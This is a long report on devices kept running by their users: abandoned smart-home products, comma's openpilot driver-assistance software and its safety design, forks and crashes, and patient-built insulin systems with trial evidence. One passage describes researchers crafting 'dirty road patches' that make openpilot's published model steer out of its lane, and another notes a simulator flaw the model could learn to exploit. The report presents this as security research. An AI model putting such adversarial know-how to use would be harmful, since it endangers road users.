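Even a willing maker may be unable to publish all of a device's software. In *Improving Legacy IoT Device Security through Open-Source Intervention*, Bradley and Barrera explain that the software may contain other companies' intellectual property and that the tools for compiling it may need a licence. Embodied largely avoided this problem because OpenMoxie is a new server that works with the robot's internal software, which owners still run as Embodied left it. Owners can change what Moxie talks about,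 but the published server code doesn't let them correct a fault in how the robot recognises a face.

In October 2025 Bose announced that the cloud service and app for its SoundTouch speakers, some of which had cost more than $1,000, would stop on 18 February 2026. The speakers would still have played music over Bluetooth or a cable, but owners would have lost features such as playing the same music in several rooms. After many complained online, Bose compromised in January. It postponed the shutdown to 6 May, promised a version of the app that works over the home network, and said it would publish the speakers' API.

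Bose published a description of the interface, which lists the commands a speaker accepts, but not the speaker's source code. Android Central's *Every smart home brand should be watching how Bose is sunsetting SoundTouch* is therefore too generous in calling this open-sourcing the software. With the description, a volunteer can write a new app or connect the speaker to a home automation system without the reverse engineering that Kociemba had to do, but can't repair a defect in the speaker's own software. Still, an interface description costs a maker little and reveals few secrets, and it may be enough for a speaker whose main problem is a missing server.

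Bose seems to have changed its mind out of concern for its reputation, since it said it had been listening to its customers and still wanted to sell them speakers. Google also still sells thermostats and faced similar complaints, but it kept to its plan. Public complaints are more effective when buyers can connect them to their next purchase, but most buyers don't know how long a maker will support a product.

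In 2024 the US Federal Trade Commission found that only 21 of 184 connected products disclosed on their web pages how long software support would last. Further searches turned up information on 60 products, according to Consumer Reports' *The Hidden Lifespan of Smart Devices*. The commission warned that failing to disclose support periods might violate the law on written warranties or count as a deceptive practice. Consumer Reports had found a similar lack of disclosure among makers of large appliances. Only 3 of 21 brands gave a support period, none longer than five years, while consumers expected such appliances to last ten.

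That survey is now two years old, but American buyers still have no general right to this information. Consumer Reports has been promoting a model state law that would require makers to disclose a support period that matches the lifespan buyers reasonably expect. The European Union has adopted mandatory support periods. Several US states have laws that require makers to supply parts, tools or manuals for repair, and in August 2026 a repair company sued three makers under Colorado's law. Bode's *Repair stories* describes the lawsuits as the first such cases in that state. The company says the makers made it hard to get what it needed for repairs, including firmware. A ruling in its favour could help independent repairers of supported equipment, but it would not by itself keep a maker's servers running.

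### Security without the maker

An unsupported device on the internet is already a security risk, which weakens the usual objection that volunteer repairs will leave devices insecure. Consumer Reports' *The Last Hurrah* calls such devices zombies, because they stay online after the patches stop and attackers can use them to spread malware or steal data. In 2024 D-Link told owners of four old router models to stop using them because a researcher had found a critical flaw that it did not plan to patch. The same year the US Department of Justice said it had disrupted a Chinese hacking operation that used Cisco and Netgear routers the makers no longer supported.

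A volunteer-maintained Nest should therefore be compared with an abandoned one, and volunteers can at least respond to new flaws. But they can also add risks. Many thermostats now connect to No Longer Evil's server, and an attacker who took it over might be able to control the heating in all those homes. OpenMoxie's developer admits that their home set-up lets devices connect without a password, and warns that this is generally a bad idea when a paid account is attached.

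The safest choice for many owners is to disconnect the device from Wi-Fi. A Nest thermostat still controls the heating offline. Moxie can't hold a conversation offline unless a computer in the house runs the language model, so disconnecting will be less useful as more devices depend on large models.

Consumer Reports recommends that before makers abandon a device, they harden it by reducing the ways someone could attack it. They should send a final update that brings all of its software up to date, and tell owners which functions they will lose. A maker could also add a local API like Bose's. If a community will take over, the maker should publish a software bill of materials, which lists the components in the device's software. Volunteers could then check whether a newly discovered flaw in a component affects the device, even without the full source code.

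Consumer Reports suggests that the final update might disable unused ports and developer access, which can conflict with repair. This removes one way for attackers to get in, but volunteers may need the same access. If Google had found a way to block the loading mode on its old thermostats, No Longer Evil would probably not exist in its present form. A maker that wants both security and repair has to give owners another means of access before it disables the old one, such as a switch that only someone holding the device can use.

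Bradley and Barrera doubt that publishing source code is enough to keep a device supported. They argue that support requires an organisation that is willing to write updates and has the skills and tools to do so. Releasing the code passes this work to somebody else but doesn't reduce it. A few volunteers could end up responsible for the firmware of many different devices. Compilers go out of date, and people lose interest as newer products appear. When the company behind monitor-io, a gadget that measures home internet quality, closed, it gave customers firmware that worked without the company's servers, but it was unclear who would maintain the firmware.

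Both projects could lose the volunteers who maintain them. Fulu's bounty rewarded the first working fix for the Nest, and nobody has promised to pay for a security patch five years later. OpenMoxie began with people who had inside knowledge of the robot, which is a great advantage, but Embodied said in its letter that it would release no further updates or patches. Because the code is published, someone else could take over if the first volunteers leave, though there is no guarantee that anyone will.

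A lock that keeps attackers from changing a device's software also stops volunteers from installing those later patches. Bradley and Barrera propose that makers design products so that someone else can take over maintenance. The maker would separate the applications, which others could rewrite with ordinary tools, from the small part of the software that controls the hardware, including any code the maker can't publish. The device would switch to a new source of updates on a set date, after the maker's server hadn't responded for long enough, or when the maker sent an instruction.

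Embodied's last update was an improvised version of the third option, and it worked only for owners who installed it in time. An automatic switch would also help when a company fails without warning. But an attacker who could block the maker's server might trigger the switch early, so the device would have to accept updates only from a successor whose signing key the maker had approved. Bradley and Barrera's design is preliminary and meant for devices much smaller than a Nest thermostat, which runs Linux. It also has to be in the device before the maker disappears, so it comes too late for most products already in people's homes.

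## openpilot: driver assistance that its users can change

The volunteers who revived Nest thermostats and Moxie robots replaced a server and left most of the device's software unchanged. Users of openpilot can change software that steers, accelerates and brakes a car. The company comma.ai (comma for short) publishes openpilot as open source and sells a $999 device to run it. The owner mounts the device on the windscreen and plugs it into the car's wiring.

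The device takes over from the car maker's lane-keeping and cruise-control functions, some of which work poorly. *三人死亡，这家想做自动驾驶界“安卓”的公司被查* (2026), an article in the Chinese car-industry publication 汽车商业评论, mentions lane keeping that constantly corrects its course and systems that tend to switch off in fast bends. An owner can therefore improve a car's driver assistance without the car maker's source code.

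### The regulator's letter

George Hotz, a hacker known for unlocking the first iPhone, founded comma in 2015. In September 2016 he presented the comma one, a kit for certain Hondas and Acuras. On 27 October the US National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA) wrote to him that it was concerned the product "would put the safety of your customers and other road users at risk". It urged him to delay sales until he could ensure the device was safe. The company had argued that the driver remained fully responsible, but NHTSA found this insufficient because some drivers would probably use the device "in a manner that exceeds its intended purpose" (letter quoted in Crowe, 2016, *Comma.ai Cancels Comma One Semi-Autonomous Driving Kit*).

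NHTSA attached an order with 15 questions, which *These Are The 15 Questions That Caused George Hotz to Cancel* (Tatarevic, 2016) goes through. The agency asked on which roads, at what speeds and in what weather the device was safe, and what testing supported the answer. It also asked how comma had made sure the device didn't interfere with the rest of the car, and what would happen if someone plugged it into an unsupported car. Hotz risked a fine of $21,000 a day if he didn't answer by 10 November.

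The order did not ban the device, but NHTSA warned that it could prohibit sales if it found a defect, as Reuters' *This Self-Driving Car Startup Just Shelved Its Device* (2016) reported. Tatarevic thought comma could have answered NHTSA's questions in a day. That seems optimistic for the questions about testing, but a company weeks from selling the device should have been able to answer them. Hotz cancelled the product the day after the order and tweeted that he would rather spend his life "building amazing tech than dealing with regulators and lawyers".

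On 30 November comma published the software, along with plans for a device that people could build themselves. The software was far from finished. When Hotz took two reporters for a drive that September, the device lost its connection to the car's sensors, and he had to leave the motorway and restart the car, according to Reuters' *US tech startup Comma.ai giving away self-driving car software* (2016).

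Korosec (2016), in *This Famous iPhone Hacker Is Releasing His Self-Driving Software Into the Wild*, wrote that the release was meant to get around regulators and improve the software faster. Half a day after the release, people were already trying to adapt the software to older Teslas and the Ford Fusion. Hotz also had a commercial reason to give the code away, which was to collect driving data. He reckoned that 100 home-built devices would give comma the second-largest network of self-driving cars, after Tesla's.

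### Who is responsible for published code

Autocar Pro's *American start-up Comma.ai releases open-source autonomous driving kit* quoted Hotz as arguing, "We're not selling a product". He compared putting the plans online to free speech. Most of the legal experts interviewed for IEEE Spectrum's *Who's Liable for George Hotz's Self-Driving Software?* agreed that the risk would fall on whoever used the code. Kit Walsh of the Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital-rights group, compared code to instructions, which the US constitution generally lets people publish even if the instructions describe something dangerous.

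Two other lawyers saw gaps in this protection. Heather Meeker said that nobody can disclaim liability for injuries from a defective product, even one they gave away, so the protection depends heavily on whether a court considers the software a product. Michael Overly pointed out that a licence binds only the people who accept it, so an injured pedestrian who hasn't accepted it could still sue for negligence.

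openpilot has the MIT licence, a permissive one. The project's README file, *openpilot*, describes it as "alpha quality software for research purposes only", disclaims any warranty and states that it is not a product. It also contains an indemnity, under which users must cover comma's costs from any claim that arises from their use of the software. If a pedestrian sued comma, the company could try to recover the money from the driver. The pedestrian could sue comma all the same, and many drivers couldn't pay.

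The free-speech argument was stronger in 2016, when comma sold nothing. Meeker said then that Hotz could be liable if he sold a product containing the software. comma now sells the device, and buyers install openpilot by typing a web address during set-up. The company's advertising promises "hands free driving for the car you already have", which would be hard to reconcile with an argument that it sells only a small computer with cameras.

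### From the camera to the steering wheel

A narrow-view camera and a wide-view camera film the road. Their images go to the driving model, which consists of two neural networks. One estimates the positions of lane lines, road edges and the car ahead, mostly for the display. The other, which is small, uses the last two seconds of driving to predict what the car should do next.

The planner then sets targets for steering and speed. In Experimental mode, the driving model sets the speed. In the ordinary mode, openpilot works like adaptive cruise control, keeping the speed the driver set and slowing down behind other cars. A control loop adjusts the commands 100 times a second, according to *comma.ai openpilot Codebase Analysis* (2026).

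Next, car-specific code translates the commands into messages for the car's internal network, because a Honda and a Toyota use different messages. The device selects the right code by reading the firmware versions of the car's control units. If it doesn't recognise the car, it works only as a dashcam, as comma explains in *What is openpilot?*. openpilot controls both steering and speed on some cars, but only steering on others, where the carmaker's own cruise control still does the braking.

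Every message between openpilot and the car passes through the panda, a separate microcontroller. The panda's safety code allows commands only while cruise control is on and blocks them as soon as the driver brakes. It also limits how strongly openpilot can steer, accelerate or brake. *Understanding the openpilot Safety Model* explains that these checks work whatever the neural network does. For this reason, comma invites users to experiment with the model, the tuning and the controls, but asks them not to change the panda's code or the driver monitoring, which uses a third camera to check that the driver is paying attention.

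Even with the limits in place, a driver has little time to react. According to comma's *Safety* documentation page, openpilot would need 0.9 seconds of maximum steering to move the car one metre sideways. A car centred in a motorway lane has slightly less than a metre on each side, so a serious model error could put a wheel over the line in under a second.

The safety code also cannot make the car brake when the model fails to. comma's design relies on openpilot being a Level 2 system, in which the car steers and controls its speed while a human supervises. The company argues that in such a system "doing nothing is always a safe option". That is true only if the driver is watching. If the model misses a stationary lorry while the driver is looking at a phone, the car will hit the lorry without openpilot breaking any of the panda's rules.

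### What comma publishes, and who changes it

| Part | Published? | Who usually changes it |
|---|---|---|
| Car-specific code and tuning | Yes | comma and outsiders |
| Safety code | Yes | comma, and outsiders who add a new brand |
| Weights of the driving model | Yes | comma |
| Code for training the driving model | No | comma |
| Driving data | A small part | comma, mainly from users' uploads |

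openpilot is therefore open-source software with an open-weight model inside it. comma has described its training method in some detail, but it trains on an internal system. It used 2.5 million minutes of driving video for version 0.11. Its largest public collection of video has 100,000 minutes, about 4% as much, and in a compressed form.

Outside contributors help most with the car-specific code. In version 0.11, MVL added support for the 2025 Acura TLX and the Honda Civic with a manual gearbox. Hacheoy added the 2018 Lexus LS 500 and enabled openpilot to stop and start again in traffic on the Lexus LS, and firestar5683 improved the steering on the Chevrolet Silverado. Raymond's argument about many eyeballs applies well here, because openpilot supports more than 300 car models and each owner can test changes on a car that comma may not have. A new model from a supported brand usually needs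 only small code changes, while a new brand needs much more code, including its own safety code.

Contributors also have access to many of the tests. Anyone can run the safety code's tests, which comma checks by inserting faults into the code and seeing whether the tests catch them. This check now takes 30 seconds instead of 45 minutes, which makes it far more practical for a volunteer. comma keeps some tests on its own hardware, including ten devices that continuously replay recorded drives.

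Installing a change is much easier with openpilot than on a Vizio television. The owner enters the web address of any version of openpilot, including forks, which are versions that other people maintain separately. One fork, sunnypilot, changes how drivers switch the assistance on and off.

### A defect that only comma could fix properly

Outsiders have less influence on the driving model. They can report bad driving in a channel on the chat service Discord, and comma responds to some requests. When users asked for a model that didn't take exits, the company provided one in version 0.8.12. Most of what comma learns probably comes from the devices, which upload road-camera video, location and car data unless the owner turns this off.

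Version 0.11, released on 17 March 2026 according to *comma.ai openpilot*, addressed a defect that any user could notice. In Experimental mode, earlier models did not reliably drive at a reasonable speed on the highway. comma's release post *openpilot 0.11* explains the cause of the defect but does not credit a particular user's report.

The driving model learns in a simulator. The old simulator altered recorded video with hand-written geometry to show what the cameras would have seen if the car had moved slightly differently. It could simulate only small changes in speed, so it gave the model few examples of a car speeding up or slowing down to the right speed. The model could also learn to exploit visual flaws in the altered video that don't exist on a real road.

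comma replaced this simulator with a world model, a neural network with 2 billion parameters that generates the video itself. Given some past frames and a steering or speed command, it predicts the next frame, so the driving model can practise in scenes nobody filmed. comma added random delays and errors to the steering and speed during training so that the driving model would learn to recover from them. It then started the model at different speeds on an empty simulated highway and checked whether it settled on a sensible one.

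On 19 January, comma added the new model to openpilot's nightly version for early testers. Usage data showed that these testers now chose Experimental mode more often than the ordinary cruise control. About eight weeks later, comma released the model to everyone. The testers' choice is reasonable evidence that the speed defect had become less annoying, though people may prefer a more comfortable system even if it is no safer.

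An outsider could have used the published code to rule out faults in the planner and the car-specific code. A fork could also have avoided the defect by letting cruise control set the speed, as the ordinary mode does. But the proper fix required a new simulator and far more driving video than comma has published.

### Miles and crashes

Published figures for openpilot's use differ widely, mostly because they come from different dates. In 2025 comma reported more than 10,000 active users and 100 million miles. *comma.ai openpilot* put the totals at more than 20,000 users and 300 million miles in March 2026, and by late 2026 comma reported over 30,000 cars and about 414 million miles. The earlier totals were also minimums, and the figures are not all measures of the same thing, since a user may own two cars and a device may go unused.

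The 414 million miles include all driving with a device in the car, whether or not openpilot was in control. In 2025, comma said that openpilot was engaged for 56% of the distance. If that share still holds, openpilot has driven about 230 million of those miles.

There is little independent evidence of how safely openpilot has driven. In 2020 Consumer Reports ranked openpilot, running on the comma two, above driver-assistance systems from Cadillac, Tesla and other car makers. The test compared how well the systems worked and how well they kept drivers attentive, but did not measure crash rates. comma has since released three more devices and replaced the driving model many times, and there seems to be no comparable test of a recent version.

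comma has some evidence of its own about attention. After it introduced a monitoring model that was better at recognising phones, drivers on a sample of 71 devices used their phones less while openpilot was on. The comparison had no control group, however, and comma measured phone use with its own model.

On 21 September 2026 NHTSA opened an investigation into openpilot and comma's last three devices, an estimated 30,000 units. It listed five crashes into stopped or slow-moving vehicles in the same lane. Three people died in two of these crashes, and 11 others were injured. *NHTSA investigates comma.ai's openpilot over 5 crashes that killed 3* (Lambert, 2026) reports that the agency has confirmed that comma's system was on or engaged in several of the crashes, and that its early review suggests openpilot may not have detected the vehicles or responded to them adequately. NHTSA also quoted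 comma's claim that openpilot "can drive for hours without intervention". In 2016 the agency had worried that drivers would rely too much on the device, and such advertising makes this more likely.

One of the fatal crashes apparently happened in Louisiana in February 2026. A Toyota RAV4 hit an empty police car stopped in the left lane with its warning lights on, killing two passengers in the back of the Toyota. The Toyota was running FrogPilot, a fork of openpilot, according to IT之家's *第三方后装智驾闯大祸* (2026), which relays reporting by the news site TechCrunch.

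The fork's changes may have had nothing to do with it. comma warns that stationary vehicles in the lane can impair openpilot's cruise control, and it limits how hard openpilot can brake. Tesla and Ford have faced similar investigations over their systems. comma announced better detection of the car ahead in *openpilot 0.10* and better reactions to parked cars in version 0.11, though it gave no figures for the second improvement.

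汽车商业评论 points out that a device can be switched on without driving the car. Investigators will have to establish which version was running, whether it was engaged, and whether openpilot or the car maker's cruise control was responsible for braking. This is harder when owners can install any version.

The three deaths in 414 million miles amount to about 0.7 per 100 million miles, while the US average is somewhat more than one, but the comparison is almost worthless. People drove many of those miles themselves, and openpilot probably does most of its driving on motorways, which have fewer deaths per mile. An attentive driver also prevents many crashes that the software would have caused. NHTSA's list includes only crashes it learned of, so the true number of deaths may be higher.

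### Attacks on a published driving model

Security researchers can study openpilot much more closely than a closed system. In 2021 Takami Sato and colleagues designed "dirty road patches", which look like ordinary dirt on the road but cause the driving model to steer the car out of its lane. Because they had the model on their own computers, they could calculate how each change to the pattern would affect the steering and use the results to keep improving the pattern. In their simulations, the car left its lane before a typical driver would have reacted.

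An attacker can download the same model and do the same calculations. Keeping the weights secret would slow an attacker down but wouldn't remove the weakness, because the attacker could buy a car and experiment with it. The panda offers little protection either, since its limits allow a metre of sideways movement in 0.9 seconds.

The researchers alerted a number of companies developing lane-centring systems, and most of those that replied said they were investigating. comma has since replaced the model that Sato and colleagues attacked. An attacker would at least have to design a new patch, but the new model isn't necessarily more resistant. Anyone can repeat the study on version 0.11 to find out, whereas the safety of a closed system depends on the maker running such tests or letting others run them.

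### When a fork weakens the limits

comma cannot prevent people from changing the safety code, because the licence allows it and the device accepts any version. It sets rules for forks instead. Under *Safety*, a fork must not disable or weaken driver monitoring or the checks against excessive steering and acceleration. If it changes the safety code, it may not use the openpilot trademark, and it must keep the full set of safety tests and pass them all, including any new tests that its changes require. comma bans forks that break these rules from its servers, together with their users.

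Some forks enforce the rules themselves. sunnypilot's *Prohibited Safety Modifications* forbids official versions from letting openpilot keep control of the speed when the driver brakes, or resume control automatically when the driver releases the pedal. Without the second rule, the car might accelerate again after a driver brakes for a pedestrian and then releases the pedal.

Other fork maintainers accept the ban. The README of Apilot, a fork with Korean documentation, warns that comma lists it as unsafe and will ban any device that uploads data. It also states that the panda code has changed and that users are responsible for accidents. A ban cuts the device off from comma's online services, but the car can still drive with the modified software. The ban also deprives comma of data from some of the devices most likely to behave dangerously. If comma later finds a better way to detect stopped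 cars, a fork's users will get it only when its maintainer adopts the change.

comma could lock the panda so that it ran only safety code signed by the company, and leave the rest of openpilot open. Owners could then still change the model and the tuning, but dangerous forks would be much harder to install. Volunteers adding a new brand, however, would need comma's approval before they could test their safety code on their own cars. And if comma closed, nobody else could correct a fault in the locked code.

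## Patient-built insulin systems: the case with clinical trials

The evidence on openpilot's safety consists mostly of mileage totals and crash reports. Users also wrote and changed a safety-critical system that doses insulin for people with type 1 diabetes. Researchers know much more about this system because they have tested it in randomised trials.

People with type 1 diabetes make little or no insulin, the hormone that lowers blood glucose, so they have to take it. Too little insulin over many years damages the eyes, kidneys and nerves, and a severe shortage can cause ketoacidosis, a dangerous build-up of acids in the blood. Too much causes hypoglycaemia, or low blood glucose, which can lead to a seizure or loss of consciousness. Many patients wear a glucose sensor and an insulin pump, but for years no commercial product used the sensor's readings to both raise and lower the pump's insulin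 delivery.

In 2013 a group of patients and relatives, frustrated by the slow approval of automated insulin systems, began building their own under the hashtag #WeAreNotWaiting (Nallicheri, Mahoney and colleagues, 2022, *Review of Automated Insulin Delivery Systems for Type 1 Diabetes*). OpenAPS and Loop, an iPhone app, both date from 2015. AndroidAPS later brought the OpenAPS algorithm to Android phones. The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA), which regulates medical devices, approved the first commercial system in September 2016.

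Nobody knows exactly how many people use the open systems. Hejla, Hawke and colleagues (2026), in *Open-source automated insulin delivery shows comparable glycemic outcomes*, write that at least 3,262 people had reported using them by March 2024. Cleal, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Examining the Emotional and Physical Health Impact*, cite an estimate of more than 10,000.

### From the sensor to the pump

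The sensor sends a glucose reading about every five minutes. Loop and AndroidAPS receive it on a phone, while the original OpenAPS used a small separate computer. The software combines the reading with the recent trend, the insulin still active in the body, any carbohydrates the user has entered and the user's settings. It predicts glucose over the next few hours, then raises, lowers or stops the pump's background flow of insulin. Newer versions of the OpenAPS algorithm can also give small extra doses. Users normally still enter their meals and take a dose for them.

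The core of all three systems is a control algorithm with hand-written rules, not a trained model with weights. Lal, Braune and colleagues (2026) point out in *Fully closed-loop systems* that the community handled dosing even for unannounced meals without artificial intelligence or machine learning. The device still makes automated decisions that could kill its user, but a programmer can trace a wrong dose to a line of code or a setting, and can change the algorithm without the kind of training data that comma does not release.

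Users found that the early systems responded too slowly to the rise in glucose after a meal, and they asked for something better. In response, the OpenAPS developers added small extra doses, called microboluses, and a function that reacts to meals nobody has entered. When Lal and colleagues published their review in January 2026, no commercial system had regulatory clearance for use without meal announcements.

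### One dosing decision, with numbers

This example uses invented numbers and is not medical advice. It follows the OpenAPS rules as Lal, Maikawa and colleagues (2021) describe them in *Full closed loop open-source algorithm performance comparison in pigs with diabetes*.

A woman eats a snack without entering it in the app. Her glucose is 170 milligrams per decilitre (mg/dl) and rising, and her target is 110. One unit of insulin lowers her glucose by about 50 mg/dl, and her pump's normal background rate is 0.8 units an hour.

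The algorithm makes several predictions of her glucose and finds the lowest point of each. The lowest point is 140 in the prediction based mainly on the insulin already active, and 190 in the one where the snack keeps raising her glucose for a while. In a third, cautious prediction, the food stops having any effect and the pump stops delivering insulin, and the lowest point is 130.

| Step | Calculation | Result |
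|---|---|---|
| Average the snack prediction and the cautious one | (190 + 130) ÷ 2 | 160 mg/dl |
| Take the higher of that and the insulin prediction | 160 or 140 | 160 mg/dl |
| Work out the insulin needed to reach the target | (160 − 110) ÷ 50 | 1.0 unit |
| Plan to give half of it now | 1.0 ÷ 2 | 0.5 units |
| Limit the dose to 30 minutes of background insulin | 0.8 × 0.5 | 0.4 units |

The pump delivers 0.4 units unless that would take her above a separate limit on total active insulin. Five minutes later the algorithm starts again with a new reading. If the snack was small, the predictions fall and the pump gives less or nothing.

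Because the algorithm halves and caps each dose, one bad prediction does little harm. A sensor that reads too high for an hour is more dangerous, because the algorithm could give repeated unnecessary doses until it reached the limit on active insulin.

### What the randomised trial found

The best evidence comes from CREATE, a New Zealand trial that Burnside, Lewis and colleagues (2022) report in *Open-Source Automated Insulin Delivery in Type 1 Diabetes*. They randomly assigned 97 people aged 7 to 70 either to a modified version of AndroidAPS with the OpenAPS algorithm (44 people) or to a control group that used a pump and a sensor with no algorithm to adjust the dose (53 people). The main measure was time in range, the share of time that glucose stayed between 70 and 180 mg/dl, during the last two weeks of the 24-week trial.

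Time in range rose from 61.2% to 71.2% with AndroidAPS and fell from 57.7% to 54.5% in the control group. After statistical adjustment, the difference was 14 percentage points, or 3 hours and 21 minutes a day. Nobody in either group had severe hypoglycaemia or ketoacidosis. Two AndroidAPS users left the trial because of connection problems.

The improvement is large and the design is strong, but the trial provides weaker evidence about rare accidents. Forty-four people over 24 weeks amount to about 20 patient-years. No severe events occurred in that time, which is still compatible with a true rate of up to about 15 per 100 patient-years.

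CREATE also didn't compare AndroidAPS with a commercial system. Nallicheri and colleagues report that in a similar trial, Control-IQ, a commercial algorithm from the pump maker Tandem, raised time in range from 61% to 71%, while the control group did not improve. The patients' algorithm therefore seems to have worked about as well as Control-IQ.

Most of the benefit probably comes from automation itself, whoever writes the code. Stahl-Pehe, Shokri-Mashhadi and colleagues (2025), in *Efficacy of automated insulin delivery systems in people with type 1 diabetes*, combined 46 randomised trials and estimated that the usual automated systems raise time in range by 20 to 24 percentage points over ordinary pump therapy. The open systems gave patients that benefit earlier and let them adjust more settings. They may also help people who can't get a commercial system. Martin de Bock, one of the CREATE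 researchers, expressed that hope in McDermid's *OpenAPS closed-loop algorithm improves glucose control in formal trial*.

### Skilled users and ordinary ones

Trial participants have staff to help them, while most users of the open systems set them up at home. *A Real-World Prospective Study of the Safety and Effectiveness of the Loop* (Lum, Bailey and colleagues, 2021) followed 558 new Loop users in the United States for six months. They were 1 to 71 years old and started with instructions from the community, without guidance from the researchers. Their average time in range rose from 67% to 73%.

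Participants had 51 confirmed cases of severe hypoglycaemia, or 18.7 per 100 person-years. Five involved a seizure or loss of consciousness. The researchers attributed one of the 51 to Loop, and that person did not lose consciousness. Before the study, participants had reported a rate of 181 per 100 person-years. Some of the apparent improvement must come from the different ways of counting, because participants reported the earlier events from memory, whereas the researchers asked about new ones every week and checked each report. The rate during the study was higher than in trials of commercial systems, though some of those trials excluded people who had recently had severe hypoglycaemia.

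Loop's users were far from typical patients. Of those who gave their income, 70% had a household income of at least $100,000, and 86% had a university degree or, if they were children, a parent with one. Their average glucose was already good before they started using Loop. The study had no control group, so it can't separate Loop's effect from the effect of being the kind of person who builds it. Another 241 people enrolled but didn't qualify for the analysis, mostly because they supplied too little data, and some may have given up on Loop.

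CREATE deals with part of this problem. It assigned people at random, and most of them had never used automated delivery, according to The Hospitalist. More recent studies have also tested the systems on people unlikely to build one. *Efficacy and Safety of Open-Source Hybrid Closed-Loop Automated Insulin Delivery* (Ma, Xu and colleagues, 2026) tested the OpenAPS algorithm on surgical patients in a Chinese hospital who had other forms of diabetes, mainly type 2. Nurses attached the devices and gave the mealtime doses. The 25 patients with the algorithm had glucose levels in range 76.4% of the time, compared with 61.2% for the 24 with an ordinary pump. The trial was too small to detect rare harms.

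Hejla and colleagues compared 143 young people in British Columbia who used open systems with 55 who used a Tandem system. They found no significant difference in time in range at any point over 18 months, and one person in each group had severe hypoglycaemia. But only 63 participants still had time-in-range data at the end, so a difference of five or six points either way remains possible. A clinic had also built and supported the open systems for these patients. Both studies suggest that users don't need technical skill to benefit from the algorithm if someone else does the technical work.

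Lal and colleagues write in their 2026 review that many people without a technical background have built a system themselves, and they consider time to set it up and willingness to accept an unapproved device more important than programming ability.

Researchers have also tested the function for unannounced meals. *Glycemic Outcomes During Outpatient Use of Automated Insulin Delivery Without Meal Announcement*, by Wilkinson, Nanayakkara and colleagues, reports on the CLOSE IT trial, in which adults used AndroidAPS for 12 weeks and entered their meals. Half of them, chosen at random, then stopped entering meals for another 12 weeks. According to preliminary results in the 2026 review, time in range was 66% for those who stopped and 69% for those who continued, a difference small enough to meet the trial's standard for "no worse". In March 2025, the Baker Heart and Diabetes Institute announced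 that a 12-month extension was under way.

These results apply to particular versions of the software. *Safety and glycemic outcomes of do-it-yourself AndroidAPS* (Gawrecki, Zozulinska-Ziolkiewicz and colleagues, 2021) reports a Polish trial in which 12 carefully selected adults all used the same version of AndroidAPS with the same main settings and no updates. Outside a trial, users can change the settings or the code at any time. Lum and colleagues' study comes closer to ordinary use because its participants ran several variants of Loop.

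### Two open algorithms, very different results

An experiment on pigs shows how much the choice of algorithm can matter. Lal, Maikawa and colleagues gave six pigs diabetes with a drug, fitted them with sensors and pumps, and ran first AndroidAPS and then Loop on each. They never entered a meal into either system. The pigs' glucose was in range 58% of the time with AndroidAPS and 35% with Loop. Overnight the figures were 90% and 22%. After lunch, pigs on Loop spent 10% of the time with low glucose, compared with 1.4% on AndroidAPS.

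When a user eats unexpectedly, AndroidAPS assumes that a meal is under way and estimates how long its effect will last. Loop makes a single prediction and, if glucose rises above it, uses the gap to correct its next prediction. The researchers think this correction made Loop give too much insulin after lunch and too little after dinner, which left glucose high into the night. They could look for the cause in the published rules of both systems, whereas many commercial algorithms are trade secrets.

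The experiment doesn't show that Loop is worse for people. Loop's users normally enter their meals, and the pigs absorbed insulin faster than humans do. AndroidAPS always went first, so the order could have affected the results, and only two pigs received its microboluses. One of the researchers, Dana Lewis, also helped create the OpenAPS algorithm, though nobody paid her for either the algorithm or the study. Still, a good trial of one open system is not evidence for another, or for the same system used differently.

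### An overdose, and pumps that anyone could command

In May 2019 the FDA warned patients and doctors against unauthorised diabetes devices after a patient received too much insulin and needed medical treatment, but survived. The sensor was authorised, but the patient used an unauthorised device to convert its signal into a glucose value, according to Healthcare Purchasing News' *FDA Safety Communication* (2019). That value went to an unauthorised dosing system. The FDA could not tell whether the glucose values were wrong or the dosing software had misread the signal, according to Health Data Management's *FDA issues warning about use of diabetes management devices*.

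One overdose among thousands of users is little evidence of how often such accidents happen, and commercial systems have accidents too. The FDA's stronger, more general point is that most parts of a home-built system are approved, but nobody has cleared them for use together, as the Los Angeles Times' *A diabetes patient hurt by a do-it-yourself pancreas prompts an FDA warning* (2019) reported. Each new combination can fail in ways that testing the parts separately would miss. Gawrecki and colleagues also used a community program, xDrip+, to calculate glucose from the sensor's signal, but they asked participants to check the sensor against a blood test at least twice a day.

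The early systems had another weakness. They needed a pump that would accept commands from an outside device, which manufacturers didn't offer. Loop originally worked with certain Medtronic pumps because they had a security flaw: they accepted what Lum and colleagues call "unsecure remote commands". The flaw let patients automate their own pumps, but it could also have let an attacker with suitable radio equipment trigger a dose. If Medtronic had fixed it, the pumps' owners would have been safer, but Loop would no longer have worked with those pumps.

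Users have since moved to other pumps. The community added support for the Omnipod in April 2019, after months of testing, and 90% of participants in Lum and colleagues' study used only that pump.

### Who takes responsibility

Developers of the open systems publish source code and instructions, and users build the app themselves. No company sells the finished system or runs a support line. Users get help from online forums, and the developers record faults and fixes in public. AndroidAPS has new users complete a sequence of safety objectives as they learn the system. For the pig experiment, Lewis supplied a code change to skip these objectives.

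This arrangement leaves the risk largely with the patient, although product liability law may not always leave it there. It also puts doctors in an awkward position. In a survey cited in *Analysis of "Hybrid Closed Loop Using a Do-It-Yourself Artificial Pancreas System"* (Wilkinson and de Bock, 2023), only 9% of diabetes professionals would raise open systems with a patient, but 47% would consider using one if they had type 1 diabetes themselves. According to a commentary summarised in ACP's *In T1DM, open-source automated insulin delivery increased glucose time in target* (2023), doctors must be willing to learn from their patients.

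Professional bodies have become more supportive since the FDA's warning. In a consensus statement, an international group described open systems as safe and effective and asked doctors and patients to decide together. Hejla and colleagues report that the American Diabetes Association and its European counterpart now recommend that professionals support patients who choose these systems. Wilkinson and de Bock would limit this support to motivated patients who personally accept the risk of an unapproved system.

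Edris, Mohamad and colleagues (2026) still excluded do-it-yourself systems "without regulatory-grade evaluation" from their review of trials in children, *Efficacy of Automated Insulin Delivery Systems in Pediatric Type 1 Diabetes*.

### From community code to a cleared device

Tidepool, a non-profit that makes diabetes software, developed its own version of Loop, called Tidepool Loop, and planned to use data from the 558-person study to support its application to the FDA. Some of the study's researchers worked for Tidepool. The FDA cleared Tidepool Loop in January 2023 under its rules for dosing software that can work with pumps and sensors from different makers.

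This meant that, for the first time, an organisation answered to the regulator for a particular version of the community's algorithm. The clearance doesn't cover the versions of Loop that people build at home. A patient who changes the code is again using an unapproved system, even if the change is an improvement.

Even the makers of cleared devices normally need a new FDA review before making a change that could significantly affect safety or effectiveness, which is a problem for AI models that improve with retraining. A predetermined change control plan lets makers get approval for some changes in advance. Congress wrote these plans into law in 2022, and the FDA finalised guidance on them for AI-enabled devices in December 2024.

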